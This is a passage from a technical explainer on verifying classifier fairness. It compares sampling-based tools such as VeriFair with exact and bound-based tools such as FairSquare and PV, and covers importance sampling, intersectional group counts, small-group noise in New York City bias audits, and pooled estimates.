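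Importance sampling is a remedy for cases where the auditor has a population model but can't draw from the group directly. The auditor draws from a more convenient distribution and then weights each person to correct for the difference. Let p(x) be the true density of people with features x within the group, and q(x) the density that the auditor actually draws from. In the form that Owen gives, the estimated positive rate is

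r̂ = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if person i gets the favourable prediction and 0 if not. The weight p/q is large for people whom the convenient distribution produces too rarely. Bastani and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to speed up VeriFair. Their printed formula leaves out the 1/n, and it uses densities for the whole population where it needs densities within the group.

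The convenient distribution must be able to produce everyone in the group who could get a favourable prediction, or the estimate will miss some of them. The weights also need a known maximum, because VeriFair's bound applies to quantities between 0 and 1. The auditor can divide every weighted outcome by that maximum to bring it into this range, but must then estimate the result more precisely by the same factor.

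Suppose an auditor can draw only men from the job-offer model but wants to estimate the women's rate. The sexes differ only in experience, and a man with x years of it gets a weight of e^(2.5 − 0.2x), which is 0.6 for 15 years and 4.5 for 5. Unequal weights make a sample less informative. Owen measures this loss by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here, 10,000 weighted men are about as informative as 3,700 women, which seems a modest loss.

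VeriFair's guarantee requires far more draws. The normal distribution allows negative years at work, and the weight grows without limit as x falls. If the auditor changes both distributions to exclude negative values, the largest weight is about 12.4. Estimating the rate then takes about 12.4², or 155, times as many draws as drawing women directly. In this example, rejection sampling would need fewer draws unless women made up less than about 1 in 155 of the population. Chugg and colleagues' guarantee for data in which some people were more likely than others to be sampled contains the same square.

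Owen describes a safeguard called a defensive mixture, in which a fixed fraction of the draws come from the true distribution. If the fraction is one tenth, no weight can exceed 10. But a maximum weight of 10 can require 100 times as many draws under VeriFair's bound. For a rare group, a tenth of those would have to come from rejection sampling, so the auditor would do ten times as much rejection sampling as she would using that method alone. A bound based on the actual variation of the weights would make the defensive mixture more useful.

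A poor choice of q can ruin the estimate. Owen gives the example of estimating the chance that a ten-task software project takes more than 70 days. Drawing task times four times longer than normal made overruns common, but 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of only 4.9, and a single draw had 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path worked much better, reducing the variance by a factor of about 1,200.

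The danger grows with the number of features. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, importance sampling needs about e^KL draws, where KL is the divergence of the true distribution from the convenient one. In the job-offer example the divergence is 0.5, so e^KL is only about 1.6. If the two distributions differed by the same amount in each of 20 independent features, the divergence would be 10 and importance sampling would need about 22,000 draws. Rejection sampling avoids this problem because the number of draws it needs depends on the group's share, not on how many features describe each person.

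### The Quick Draw experiment

VeriFair's largest test was the dog-sketch classifier, a recurrent neural network that reads a sketch as a sequence of pen strokes and was trained on Google's Quick Draw collection. Bastani and colleagues trained two generative networks as population models, one producing dog sketches in the style of Americans and the other in the style of everyone else. The networks have about 16 million parameters in total. Each population model generates its own group directly, so VeriFair didn't need rejection sampling.

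The requirement was equal opportunity with a threshold of 0.85. At Δ = 10⁻⁵, VeriFair took 301 seconds and 14,000 samples to reach a verdict. At Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it took 606 seconds and 28,000 samples, although the paper's introduction gives the time as 697 seconds. The number of samples doubled, whereas the sample-size formula predicts an increase of about 57%, but the stopping point varies from run to run and VeriFair draws samples in batches of 1,000.

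The verdict was "unfair". The true ratio was about 0.59, which gave a margin of about 0.26, four times that of the job-offer classifier under the 80% rule. If the classifier had recognised American dogs as often as the job-offer classifier accepts men, about 600 draws per group would have been enough at Δ = 10⁻⁵. It probably needed more draws because its positive rates were low, as the network's reported accuracy is only 18.8%.

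Bastani and colleagues then moved the threshold, 1 − c, towards the true value, trying values of c from 0.35 to 0.45 in steps of 0.01, with Δ = 10⁻⁵. At c = 0.40, VeriFair took 84 hours, about a thousand times as long as at c = 0.15. At c = 0.41, it timed out after 96 hours without an answer. They ran each setting only once because the runs took so long.

These times fit the formula. A thousandfold increase implies that the margin at c = 0.40 was between 0.007 and 0.008, which puts the true value of c just below 0.41. The run at c = 0.41 would then have finished, but after weeks rather than days. In practice, when a user runs out of time, the true value is much more likely to be close to the threshold than exactly on it.

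An auditor can often predict when a run will be long. After n draws, the total required is roughly n × (current error / estimated margin)². In the job-offer example, 1,000 draws give an error of 0.166 and a margin of 0.064, which predicts about 6,700 draws in total, compared with the actual 6,170. The forecast is unreliable when the estimate is so close to the threshold that chance alone could have put it on the other side.

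### A tolerance band around the threshold

Engineers who test random systems by simulation have long had the same difficulty with thresholds. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes the usual solution, which is to accept either answer when the true value lies in a band around the threshold, called an indifference region. With such a band, Wald's sequential test stops with probability 1, whatever the true value is.

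VeriFair could also use a band, such as 0.01 on either side of the threshold. It would stop as soon as it reached an ordinary verdict or the error of the ratio fell to 0.01. In the second case, it would answer "fair" if the estimate was at or above the threshold and "unfair" otherwise. With the job-offer classifier's rates and Δ = 0.05, this limits the run to about 248,000 draws per group. At a threshold of 0.864, the ordinary method needs 920 million, so the band eliminates more than 99.9% of the draws.

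In exchange, the auditor gives up the guarantee inside the band. With a threshold of 0.80, the chance of certifying a classifier as fair when its true ratio is 0.7999 could be nearly one half. An auditor who considers this mistake worse than failing a fair classifier can answer "unfair" whenever the run reaches its limit without an ordinary verdict. A "fair" verdict then keeps its full guarantee, but a classifier with a ratio between 0.80 and 0.82 may fail even though it meets the requirement. The auditor could also report that the result is too close to call and that the true ratio is within 0.02 of the threshold.

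One practical reason to accept some band is that the last decimal places of a fairness measure can depend on the computer. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, repeated fairness audits with the same models, records and thresholds while changing how the hardware did its arithmetic. Changing only the arithmetic altered none of the 228 verdicts checked in their main tests, which covered a language model and several smaller classifiers. However, when they weighted the records to match the population, one statistical parity gap moved from 0.04999 to as much as 0.0503, crossing the limit of 0.05. That shift of 0.0003 is larger than the margin that VeriFair would need 920 million draws per group to resolve.

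Zhang and Chu also tested a larger change by running a 24-billion-parameter language model in an 8-bit number format, which companies use to make such models cheaper to run. The model then selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its gap between the sexes fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, so it passed an audit it had failed. When both versions selected the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed again. A band of 0.001 would cover the shift of 0.0003 but not this one of 0.015. Because the 8-bit version makes different decisions about many people, an auditor should verify it as a separate classifier.

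## Checking every combination of sensitive features

A verifier that compares women with men needs two positive rates. If it must also compare seven categories of race and ethnicity, it needs 14 rates, one for each combination of sex and category. Each further sensitive feature multiplies the number of compound groups by the number of categories it has. Five age bands would turn the 14 groups into 70, and a yes-or-no feature such as disability would turn those into 140. With k yes-or-no features there are 2^k groups, which is over a thousand for ten features and over a million for twenty. Adding a feature that isn't sensitive, such as college rank, leaves the number of groups unchanged.

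### The cost of getting every rate right

To find the largest gap, a verifier needs accurate rates for all the groups at once, because a large error in any one of them could make it look like the most or least favoured group. Hoeffding's inequality limits each group's chance of an error larger than ε to 2e^(−2nε²), and the chances for G groups add up, as they did for the two rates in the 80% rule. Statisticians call this the union bound. Setting the sum equal to the error probability Δ gives the number of draws per group:

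G × 2e^(−2nε²) = Δ, so n = ln(2G/Δ) / (2ε²)

total draws = G × ln(2G/Δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose an auditor wants every rate to within 0.05, with a 5% chance that any of them misses:

| Yes-or-no features | Groups | Draws per group | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 877 | 1,754 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,016 | 4,064 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,431 | 45,792 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,125 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,511 | 3.7 billion |

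Each new feature adds only about 139 draws per group, but it doubles the number of groups. The looseness of the union bound adds little to the number of draws. If errors in 1,024 groups are independent and each has probability exactly Δ/1,024, the probability of at least one error is 4.9%, while the union bound gives 5%.

A verifier that only runs the classifier needs more samples as the number of groups grows, because the classifier could reject everyone in an unsampled group without the verifier noticing. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* also finds that the samples needed to measure the worst-case gap grow exponentially with the number of sensitive features. It proposes tolerating exceptions in a small share of the groups, so that the number of samples grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. For ten yes-or-no features, this reduces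 a factor of 1,024 to 32. Solvers that analyse the classifier's structure can avoid listing the groups.

The table counts only people who belong to a group that is not yet full. If the 1,024 groups are equally common, a verifier that sorts everyone it generates into groups must generate about 2.3 million people to fill them all. If it instead fills each group separately by rejection sampling, it must generate 2.2 billion.

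Rare groups take much longer to check. Suppose each of the ten features divides the population 80 to 20, independently of the others. The rarest group then makes up 0.2¹⁰ of the population, or about one person in 9.8 million, and the verifier has to generate about 21 billion people to find 2,125 of its members. At 50 to 110 microseconds per person, the speed of VeriFair's Python test problems, that would take 12 to 26 days.

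### The enumeration charge against VeriFair

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022) introduce FVGM, their own verifier for linear classifiers, in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*. They criticise VeriFair for "extensively enumerating the conditional probabilities" of a prediction given the sensitive features, which they say takes a lot of computation. In the earlier Justicia paper, Ghosh and colleagues made nearly the opposite criticism, that VeriFair considers only a single sensitive feature.

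Neither description quite fits. Bastani and colleagues do give a requirement for several minority groups, which joins one comparison per group with "and":

r(g) / r(majority) ≥ 1 − c, for every minority group g

They call this extension straightforward, but all of their experiments compare just two groups. In those experiments, VeriFair had two conditional probabilities to estimate.

Extending VeriFair to many groups would indeed mean enumerating them. The user would write one comparison for each minority group, and VeriFair would draw samples from every group. With 1,024 groups, there would be 1,023 comparisons with two rates each, so VeriFair would allow each rate an error chance of Δ/2,046. If every minority group had the women's rate from the job-offer example and the majority had the men's, VeriFair would need about 9,800 draws per group instead of 6,170 under the 80% rule with Δ = 0.05,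 or about 10 million in total.

VeriFair could need far more draws if the groups' rates differ. Because it draws equally from every group, the group whose ratio is closest to the threshold determines the number of draws for all of them. If 1,023 ratios were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the lowest would typically be about 0.0002 above the threshold. VeriFair would then need nearly a billion draws from each group, or about a trillion in total. A verifier that stopped sampling each minority group once that group's comparison was settled would need only a few billion in total.

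VeriFair's rule for "and", as printed, also causes unnecessary sampling, because it gives a result only when both sides have one. A single failed comparison is enough to make a classifier unfair, but under this rule VeriFair would keep sampling until it had decided all the other comparisons.

To check the disparate impact ratio instead, the user would have to compare every group with every other, which takes over a million comparisons for 1,024 groups. These comparisons all use the same 1,024 estimated rates, so a better rule would divide Δ among those rates instead of counting each time a rate is used in a comparison.

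Ghosh and colleagues tested four verifiers on 100 problems made from five datasets. VeriFair solved more than 90, Justicia about 80 and FairSquare at most five, while FVGM solved all 100 and was 10 to 100 times faster than the others. The problems differed in how many non-sensitive features they included, so the tests didn't measure how much longer verification takes when sensitive features are added.

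In the Justicia paper's own comparison, VeriFair took 296 seconds on one decision tree and Justicia took 0.2 seconds. According to the paper, VeriFair was handling one sensitive feature, so a long list of groups can't explain the difference, but a small margin or low positive rates might.

The criticism accurately describes how VeriFair would handle many sensitive features, but it applies to any verifier that checks the groups one by one, whether or not it uses sampling. Justicia has a mode that calculates each group's rate in turn, and that mode's running time also grew exponentially in Ghosh and colleagues' tests.

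### Why splitting groups lowers the ratio

Checking more groups can change the result as well as the computation required. Ghosh and colleagues used Justicia on a classifier trained on Adult, a widely used benchmark drawn from US census records. When they increased the number of compound groups from 5 to 40, the disparate impact ratio fell from about 0.9 to 0.3.

Some fall was to be expected, because splitting groups can never raise the true ratio. If a group g consists of smaller groups g₁, g₂ and so on, with shares s₁, s₂ and so on that add up to 1, then

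r(g) = s₁·r(g₁) + s₂·r(g₂) + …

A group's acceptance rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so at least one subgroup has a rate as low or lower, and at least one has a rate as high or higher. Splitting groups further therefore can't raise the lowest rate or reduce the highest, which means the disparate impact ratio can't rise and the statistical parity gap can't shrink. In the earlier example with acceptance rates of 80% and 40%, the ratio is 1 when the auditor compares women with men, and 0.5 when she splits both by age.

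So if the 40 groups in the Adult experiment subdivide the original 5, only the size of the fall in the ratio is informative. Ghosh and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that people marginalised by one feature, such as race, fare even worse if they are also marginalised by another, such as sex, but the ratio alone doesn't establish this. In the 80% and 40% example, older women and younger men are the least favoured groups, although no sex or age group is disadvantaged overall.

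By the same arithmetic, a classifier that breaches the 80% rule for a single feature must also breach it for any compound groups that include that feature. Ten yes-or-no features have only 20 single-feature groups, so it makes sense to check those first. If the classifier passes, the auditor still has to check the 1,024 compound groups. A fixed threshold of 0.8 also becomes harder to meet with every feature the auditor adds.

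### How noise inflates the largest gap

The measured ratio tends to fall even when the true one doesn't. Suppose an auditor has 100 people from each of 40 groups, and every group has a true positive rate of 0.5. Each measured rate then has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

The highest of 40 such rates is on average about 2.16 standard deviations above 0.5, and the lowest is about as far below. The apparent gap is therefore about 4.32 × 0.05, or 0.22, and the apparent ratio is about 0.65. An auditor who applied the 80% rule to these figures would almost always report that a perfectly even classifier had breached it.

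If the auditor sorted the same 4,000 people into 5 groups of 800, the apparent gap would be about 0.04 and the apparent ratio about 0.92. A lower true rate makes the apparent ratio worse. With 40 groups of 100 and a true rate of 0.2, it is only about 0.4.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this upward bias affects every common summary measure of group differences they identified, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The bias is largest when some groups are small. In Adult, some groups defined by race and sex have fewer than 50 people, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one person.

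This makes the fall in Justicia's ratio from 0.9 to 0.3 harder to interpret. Justicia's calculation is exact, but it starts from probabilities estimated from part of the dataset. One of its modes estimates them separately for each group, so the noise in the small groups carries over into the ratio. Another mode uses the same probabilities for every group, which avoids that noise but ignores real differences between the groups in features such as education.

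For one summary, the variance of the rates across groups, Lum and colleagues give the exact size of the bias:

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/G) × Σ σ²

Here σ is the standard error of a group's measured rate, and the sum runs over all G groups. In the example with 40 equal groups, the true variance is zero, so the measured variance, which averages 0.0025, is all noise. An auditor can correct for this by estimating the last term and subtracting it. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) recommend reporting zero when the result is negative, because a variance can't be negative. They also warn against comparing uncorrected measures across different ways of grouping people, since the amount of bias changes with the grouping. That warning applies to a comparison of 5 groups with 40.

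An auditor can estimate how much the noise makes the result vary by bootstrapping, or drawing many new samples from the existing one. Each new sample adds noise of its own, which inflates the measured differences further, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second correction. When they tried this on the Adult dataset, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between the groups and the corrected one did not.

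The variance can't replace the gap, though. If a classifier accepts nobody from one group and half of the people in each of the other 1,023, the gap is 0.5 but the standard deviation of the rates is only 0.016.

A verifier that uses the union bound avoids false alarms of this kind. With 100 draws from each of 40 groups and Δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in each rate by 0.19. A measured gap of 0.22 is consistent with any true gap from zero to about 0.6, so the verifier would report that it needs more samples instead of returning a verdict.

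### Small groups in New York's bias audits

An auditor who works from records of real applicants can't ask for more samples. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rule, which took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

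Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the rate of the most selected category. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two. The employer must publish the results, but the rule sets no minimum ratio. One of its worked examples has about 2,600 applicants:

| Comparison | Categories | Lowest ratio | Category with the lowest ratio | Applicants in it |
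|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 0.979 | Women | 1,181 |
| Race and ethnicity | 7 | 0.84 | Black or African American | 390 |
| Both combined | 14 | 0.789 | Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 |

The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in the last row. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The lowest ratio in the combined comparison would then have been 0.806, for Black men, so one applicant determines whether the lowest ratio is above or below four-fifths.

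The rule allows the auditor to leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. DCWP added this exception after the companies Holistic AI and retrain.ai, among others, raised concerns about sample sizes in public comments.

In the worked example, 2% is about 51 people, so the auditor could leave out three of the 14 categories: Native American or Alaska Native women, Native American or Alaska Native men, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. The lowest remaining ratio would be 0.806. Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups from an analysis may further marginalise already marginalised people. The auditor must still publish the numbers for the excluded categories, which limits this harm because readers can work out the missing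 ratios.

A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small, because the noise in its selection rate depends on the number of people. The rule's second worked example, for a tool that scores applicants, has 168 people in its combined categories. Two per cent of that is just over three, so the auditor must include two categories with four people each. The lowest ratio is 0.33, because 3 of 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 75% of people in the highest-scoring categories. If the true rate were one half in every category, chance alone would produce a ratio this low in well over half of such audits. An auditor with a million applicants could leave out a category of 19,000 people, even though the standard error of its selection rate would be below 0.004.

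DCWP also lets employers that use the same tool combine their records for an audit. An employer may rely on that audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Combining records makes the small categories larger, but the resulting ratios describe the combined applicants, and one employer's applicants may fare differently.

### Pooling information across groups

An auditor with few records can also improve the estimate for a small group by using data from the other groups. The simplest method moves each group's measured rate towards the overall rate:

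pooled estimate = w × group's measured rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is again the standard error of the group's measured rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. A large group has a small σ, so its estimate stays close to its measured rate, while a small group's estimate moves most of the way to the overall rate.

Take the first New York example, where the overall selection rate is 47.5%, and suppose that τ is 0.05:

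| Category | Applicants | Weight w | Measured rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 0.81 | 52.2% | 51.3% |
| Black men | 226 | 0.69 | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.15 | 41.2% | 46.6% |

The ratio for the 17 women rises from 0.79 to 0.91. Black men become the least favoured group, with a ratio of 0.85 calculated from many more applicants.

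The result depends on τ, which the auditor must estimate from the same data. The variance of the 14 measured rates is 0.0013, and their squared standard errors average 0.0035. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a negative number, so the best estimate of τ is zero, and every group's pooled estimate would be 47.5%. Without the three smallest groups, both figures are about 0.0014, so the estimate of τ is still close to zero. The differences in the example are about as large as chance would produce. But a sample this small can't show that the true rates are equal, and an auditor who set τ to zero would be assuming that they are.

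Pooling reduces false alarms about small groups, but it can also hide real unfairness towards them. Suppose the true selection rate for the Native American or Alaska Native women were 30%, or about 0.57 of the white men's measured rate. With τ at 0.05, their pooled estimate would average about 45%, giving a ratio of 0.88.

A more detailed method estimates a separate effect for each sensitive feature and adds them up. For ten yes-or-no features, this takes 11 numbers instead of 1,024 rates. It works well if the features act separately, but fails if the unfairness depends on how they combine. In the 80% and 40% example, the method would find no effect of sex or age and estimate a rate of 60% for all four groups.

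*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* describes a related shortcut by Molina and Loiseau, which uses the differences for single features to bound the differences between compound groups with high probability. This is difficult because, as the same example shows, rates can be equal for each single feature and still differ twofold between compound groups.

Methods for very small groups are still incomplete. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) both report that earlier methods improve either the error ranges or the Bayesian models. Both identify no method that measures uncertainty, handles extremely sparse groups and works for any fairness measure. The pooled estimates above also lack a guarantee like VeriFair's Δ, because their accuracy depends on how similar the groups really are.

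## Exact calculation and the number of features

Non-sensitive features don't add groups, but they make each group's rate harder to calculate exactly. Suppose an auditor wants the exact positive rate for women, and the classifier uses m yes-or-no features. Feature enumeration has to run the classifier on all 2^m combinations, so each new feature doubles the work. The table assumes a computer that checks a million combinations a second. The last column gives the earlier Hoeffding figure for estimating the same rate to within 0.03.

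| Yes-or-no features | Combinations | Time to check them all | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds | 2,435 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 second | 2,435 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes | 2,435 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years | 2,435 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years | 2,435 |

Many real features have more than two values, which makes the list of combinations grow faster. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) introduces MiniACSIncome, a benchmark in which neural networks predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. There are 2 combinations with sex as the only feature, 38,000 with four features, and 2.4 billion with eight.

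### Why exact rates are hard to calculate

A cleverer method might avoid going through the whole list, but there is good reason to think no method is fast for every classifier. Deciding whether a classifier accepts any combination is a search problem, since one accepted combination is enough to answer yes, while finding how many it accepts is a counting problem. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of the counting problems in which a computer can quickly check any one candidate. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

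Calculating an exact positive rate is #P-hard. Any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables can be treated as a classifier that accepts the combinations that make the formula true. If the population model sets each feature by a fair coin toss, the positive rate is the number of solutions divided by 2^m. A fast way to calculate the rate would therefore also give a fast way to count the solutions, and so to check whether the formula has any. That would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, though this is unproven.

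Exact calculation is still hard when features are continuous. The accepted people then correspond to a region of space, and Albarghouthi and colleagues note that calculating the volume of even a single convex shape with flat sides is #P-hard. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is also #P-hard for neural networks with uniformly distributed inputs.

These results describe the worst case, and many classifiers are easier to check exactly. If the features are independent, the exact rate of a decision tree with 20 leaves is a sum of at most 20 products, however many features the data contain. Some scoring systems are also easy. With 30 independent yes-or-no features, each worth a whole number of points from 0 to 10, there are at most 301 possible totals. A program can take the features one at a time and update the probability of each total, which takes about 9,000 steps instead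 of a billion.

### Why the number of draws stays the same

A sampling verifier records a single yes or no from the classifier for each person. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that these outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and that the draws are independent, so its bound doesn't depend on whether the classifier uses three features or three thousand. VeriFair's adaptive bound doesn't contain the number of features either.

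More features can still make each draw slower, because the population model has to generate more values and the classifier has to process them. If the time per person is proportional to the number of features, going from 30 features to 60 doubles the time for sampling and multiplies the time for enumeration by about two billion. A new feature can also change the classifier's decisions, and therefore the rates and the margin, which may raise or lower the number of draws needed.

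Sampling avoids the counting problem by accepting an error of ε and a small chance of being wrong. Suppose a classifier with 100 yes-or-no features accepts exactly one combination, and all combinations are equally likely. A sampling verifier would almost certainly draw only rejected combinations, so it could not distinguish this classifier from one that rejects everybody. That hardly matters if the auditor wants a rate to within 0.03, but it matters a great deal for the ratio of two tiny rates, which takes an enormous number of draws to establish by sampling.

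### How FairSquare works

Programs that search for a single solution have become much faster. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for one common kind of optimisation problem between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. FairSquare uses a related kind of search program to bound probabilities.

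*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) illustrates FairSquare with a variant of the job-offer example. The employer hires anyone whose college ranks 5th or better or whose years of experience exceed their college's rank minus 5. College rank has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and experience has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. For members of a minority, the population model adds 5 to the college rank. The minority's hiring rate must be more than 0.9 times the majority's.

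FairSquare proceeds as follows:

1. Translate the classifier and the population model into a logical formula. Each random draw in the population model becomes a coordinate, so each possible person is a point in space and the people the employer hires form a region.
2. Ask an SMT solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a formula, to find a box that lies entirely inside this region. A box is a range for each coordinate, such as a rank of at most 15 and more than 10 years of experience.
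3. Calculate the box's probability. The draws are independent, so this is the product of one probability for each coordinate.
4. Add it to a running total, and require later boxes not to overlap this one. The total is a lower bound on the probability of being hired.
5. Do the same for the people the employer rejects. One minus their total is an upper bound on the probability of being hired.
6. Combine the bounds for the two groups into bounds on the ratio. Stop if these are both on the same side of the threshold, and otherwise find more boxes.

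Here are eight boxes, chosen by hand, with the share of each group that falls inside them:

| College rank | Years of experience | Outcome | Share of majority | Share of minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or less | over 10 | hired | 0.079 | 0.033 |
| 5 or less | 10 or less | hired | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | hired | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 15 to 20 | over 15 | hired | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| over 15 | 10 or less | rejected | 0.421 | 0.467 |
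| over 20 | 10 to 15 | rejected | 0.236 | 0.287 |
| over 25 | 15 to 20 | rejected | 0.068 | 0.094 |
| 10 to 15 | 5 or less | rejected | 0.015 | 0.007 |

The first four boxes contain 13.0% of the majority and the last four contain 73.9%, so the majority's hiring rate is between 0.130 and 0.261. The minority's is between 0.057 and 0.145. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.22 to 1.12, which isn't enough for a verdict. The boxes follow the boundary between hired and rejected people in steps of 5. Steps of 2.5 would be enough to prove that the ratio is below 0.9. (Its true value is about 0.48.)

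FairSquare's bounds barely move unless it finds boxes with a high probability. It approximates each bell curve by five flat steps, which the solver can handle, and searches for boxes above a minimum size. When none are left, it lowers the minimum. It also stretches each box as far as possible in every direction. When Albarghouthi and colleagues turned off both the stretching and the approximation on two test problems, the bounds on the ratio never came within the range from 0.01 to 4.

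### What the guarantee adds

Albarghouthi and colleagues call the search for boxes "sampling", but it differs from VeriFair's sampling. VeriFair draws random people, while FairSquare finds boxes that each contain infinitely many possible people and calculates the total probability of each box. FairSquare's bounds hold whichever boxes the solver finds, so its verdicts need no Δ, provided the software works as intended.

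The boxes also serve as a certificate. An outsider can check that each box lies in the right region, that none overlap and that the probabilities add up, without trusting the program that found them. VeriFair produces no comparable proof, although anyone with access to the classifier and the population model can rerun it with new random draws. When Δ is 10⁻¹⁰, an auditor probably gains more from being able to check the proof than from removing the remaining chance that unlucky samples led to a wrong answer.

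The amount of computation needed for the guarantee depends on the shape of the decision boundary. The original job-offer classifier's accepted region consists of only two boxes, one for applicants from colleges ranked 5th or better and one for applicants from lower-ranked colleges who have more than 5 years of experience. For women, the boxes' probabilities are 0.023 and 0.822, which add up to the exact acceptance rate of 0.845. Boxes can only approximate a slanted boundary, by forming a staircase. With ten steps along each feature, the staircase takes roughly 10 boxes for two features and 100,000 for six.

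### FairSquare and VeriFair on 39 problems

Bastani and colleagues compared the two tools on the FairSquare benchmark, which combines 13 classifiers with three population models. The classifiers use between one and six features to predict whether a person has a high income. They include decision trees with up to 44 nodes, linear classifiers, and neural networks with one or two hidden units. The threshold was 0.85 (c = 0.15), and each tool had 900 seconds per problem.

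VeriFair was faster on 30 of the 39 problems, including all 12 of the largest. It finished every problem, while FairSquare timed out on four. FairSquare was faster on nine problems, eight of which used the simplest population model, in which all the features are independent. Its largest advantage was on a tree with 14 nodes, which took FairSquare 4.1 seconds and VeriFair 120.4.

FairSquare was faster on that tree because of the programming language, since VeriFair took only 0.40 seconds on the C++ version. Rewriting the program wouldn't help FairSquare, which translates it into a formula instead of running it. Bastani and colleagues rewrote only one other problem, the one on which VeriFair had been slowest, and its time fell from 190 seconds to 0.58. FairSquare had timed out on that problem. Rewriting made VeriFair over 300 times faster on both problems, and it had never been more than 30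 times slower than FairSquare, so it would probably have been faster on all 39 if they had rewritten the rest.

The linear classifiers show the effect of adding features most directly. These are the results with the most complicated population model:

| Features | People VeriFair used | VeriFair's time (seconds) | FairSquare's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14,392 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 11,113 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
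| 5 | 12,147 | 3.8 | 496.7 |
| 6 | 11,765 | 3.9 | 87.8 |

VeriFair's sample size and running time hardly change as the number of features grows. FairSquare's running time rises steeply and then falls at six features, so it depends on more than the number of features. Four classifiers are too few to establish a growth rate.

FairSquare's running times also vary between experiments. It solved 32 of the 39 problems in the original tests by Albarghouthi and colleagues. One failure was the six-feature linear classifier with independent features, where the true ratio is exactly 1 because sex is unrelated to everything else. After 900 seconds, FairSquare had narrowed the ratio only to between 0.02 and 35.3. In Bastani and colleagues' comparison, it solved the same problem in 5.4 seconds but timed out on two trees it had solved originally.

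All of these classifiers are tiny. The largest neural network in the benchmark has 37 parameters. FairSquare doesn't support programs with open-ended loops, so it can't run on the dog-sketch classifier from VeriFair's largest test.

### Newer verifiers with guaranteed bounds

Boetius and colleagues kept FairSquare's boxes but replaced the slow solver. Their verifier, PV, starts with one box containing everybody and calculates limits on the classifier's score within it. In the hiring example, the score could be experience minus rank plus 5, with a positive score meaning "hire". For people with 10 to 15 years of experience and a college rank of 5 to 10, the score is between 5 and 15, so the employer hires all of them. For people with the same experience and a rank of 15 to 20, the score is between −5 and 5, which allows either decision, so PV splits the box and calculates limits for each part.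 For neural networks, it calculates the limits layer by layer. The limits may be wider than necessary, but they always contain the true scores.

For the neural networks in the FairSquare benchmark, PV took a median of 4 seconds on the problems that both tools solved, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare. PV also solved four problems on which FairSquare timed out after 15 minutes. These experiments ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

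MiniACSIncome was a harder test. With networks of ten neurons, PV solved each problem with up to seven features in under 30 minutes, but exceeded the one-hour limit at eight. Plain enumeration was faster for up to three features and slower after that. The number of neurons mattered much less than the number of features. With four features, PV's running time hardly changed as networks grew to 10,000 neurons in a single layer. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks predicted no better on this task, and may have had equally simple boundaries between acceptance and rejection.

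They also tested PV on collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The task was to find how often a network breaks a safety rule on uniformly random inputs. For one network, PV narrowed the rate to between 1.12% and 1.75% in an hour. An earlier tool took almost nine hours to find the exact rate, 1.43%. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 383,000 random inputs would give an equally narrow range with 99.9% confidence, and a network of this size can process them in seconds.

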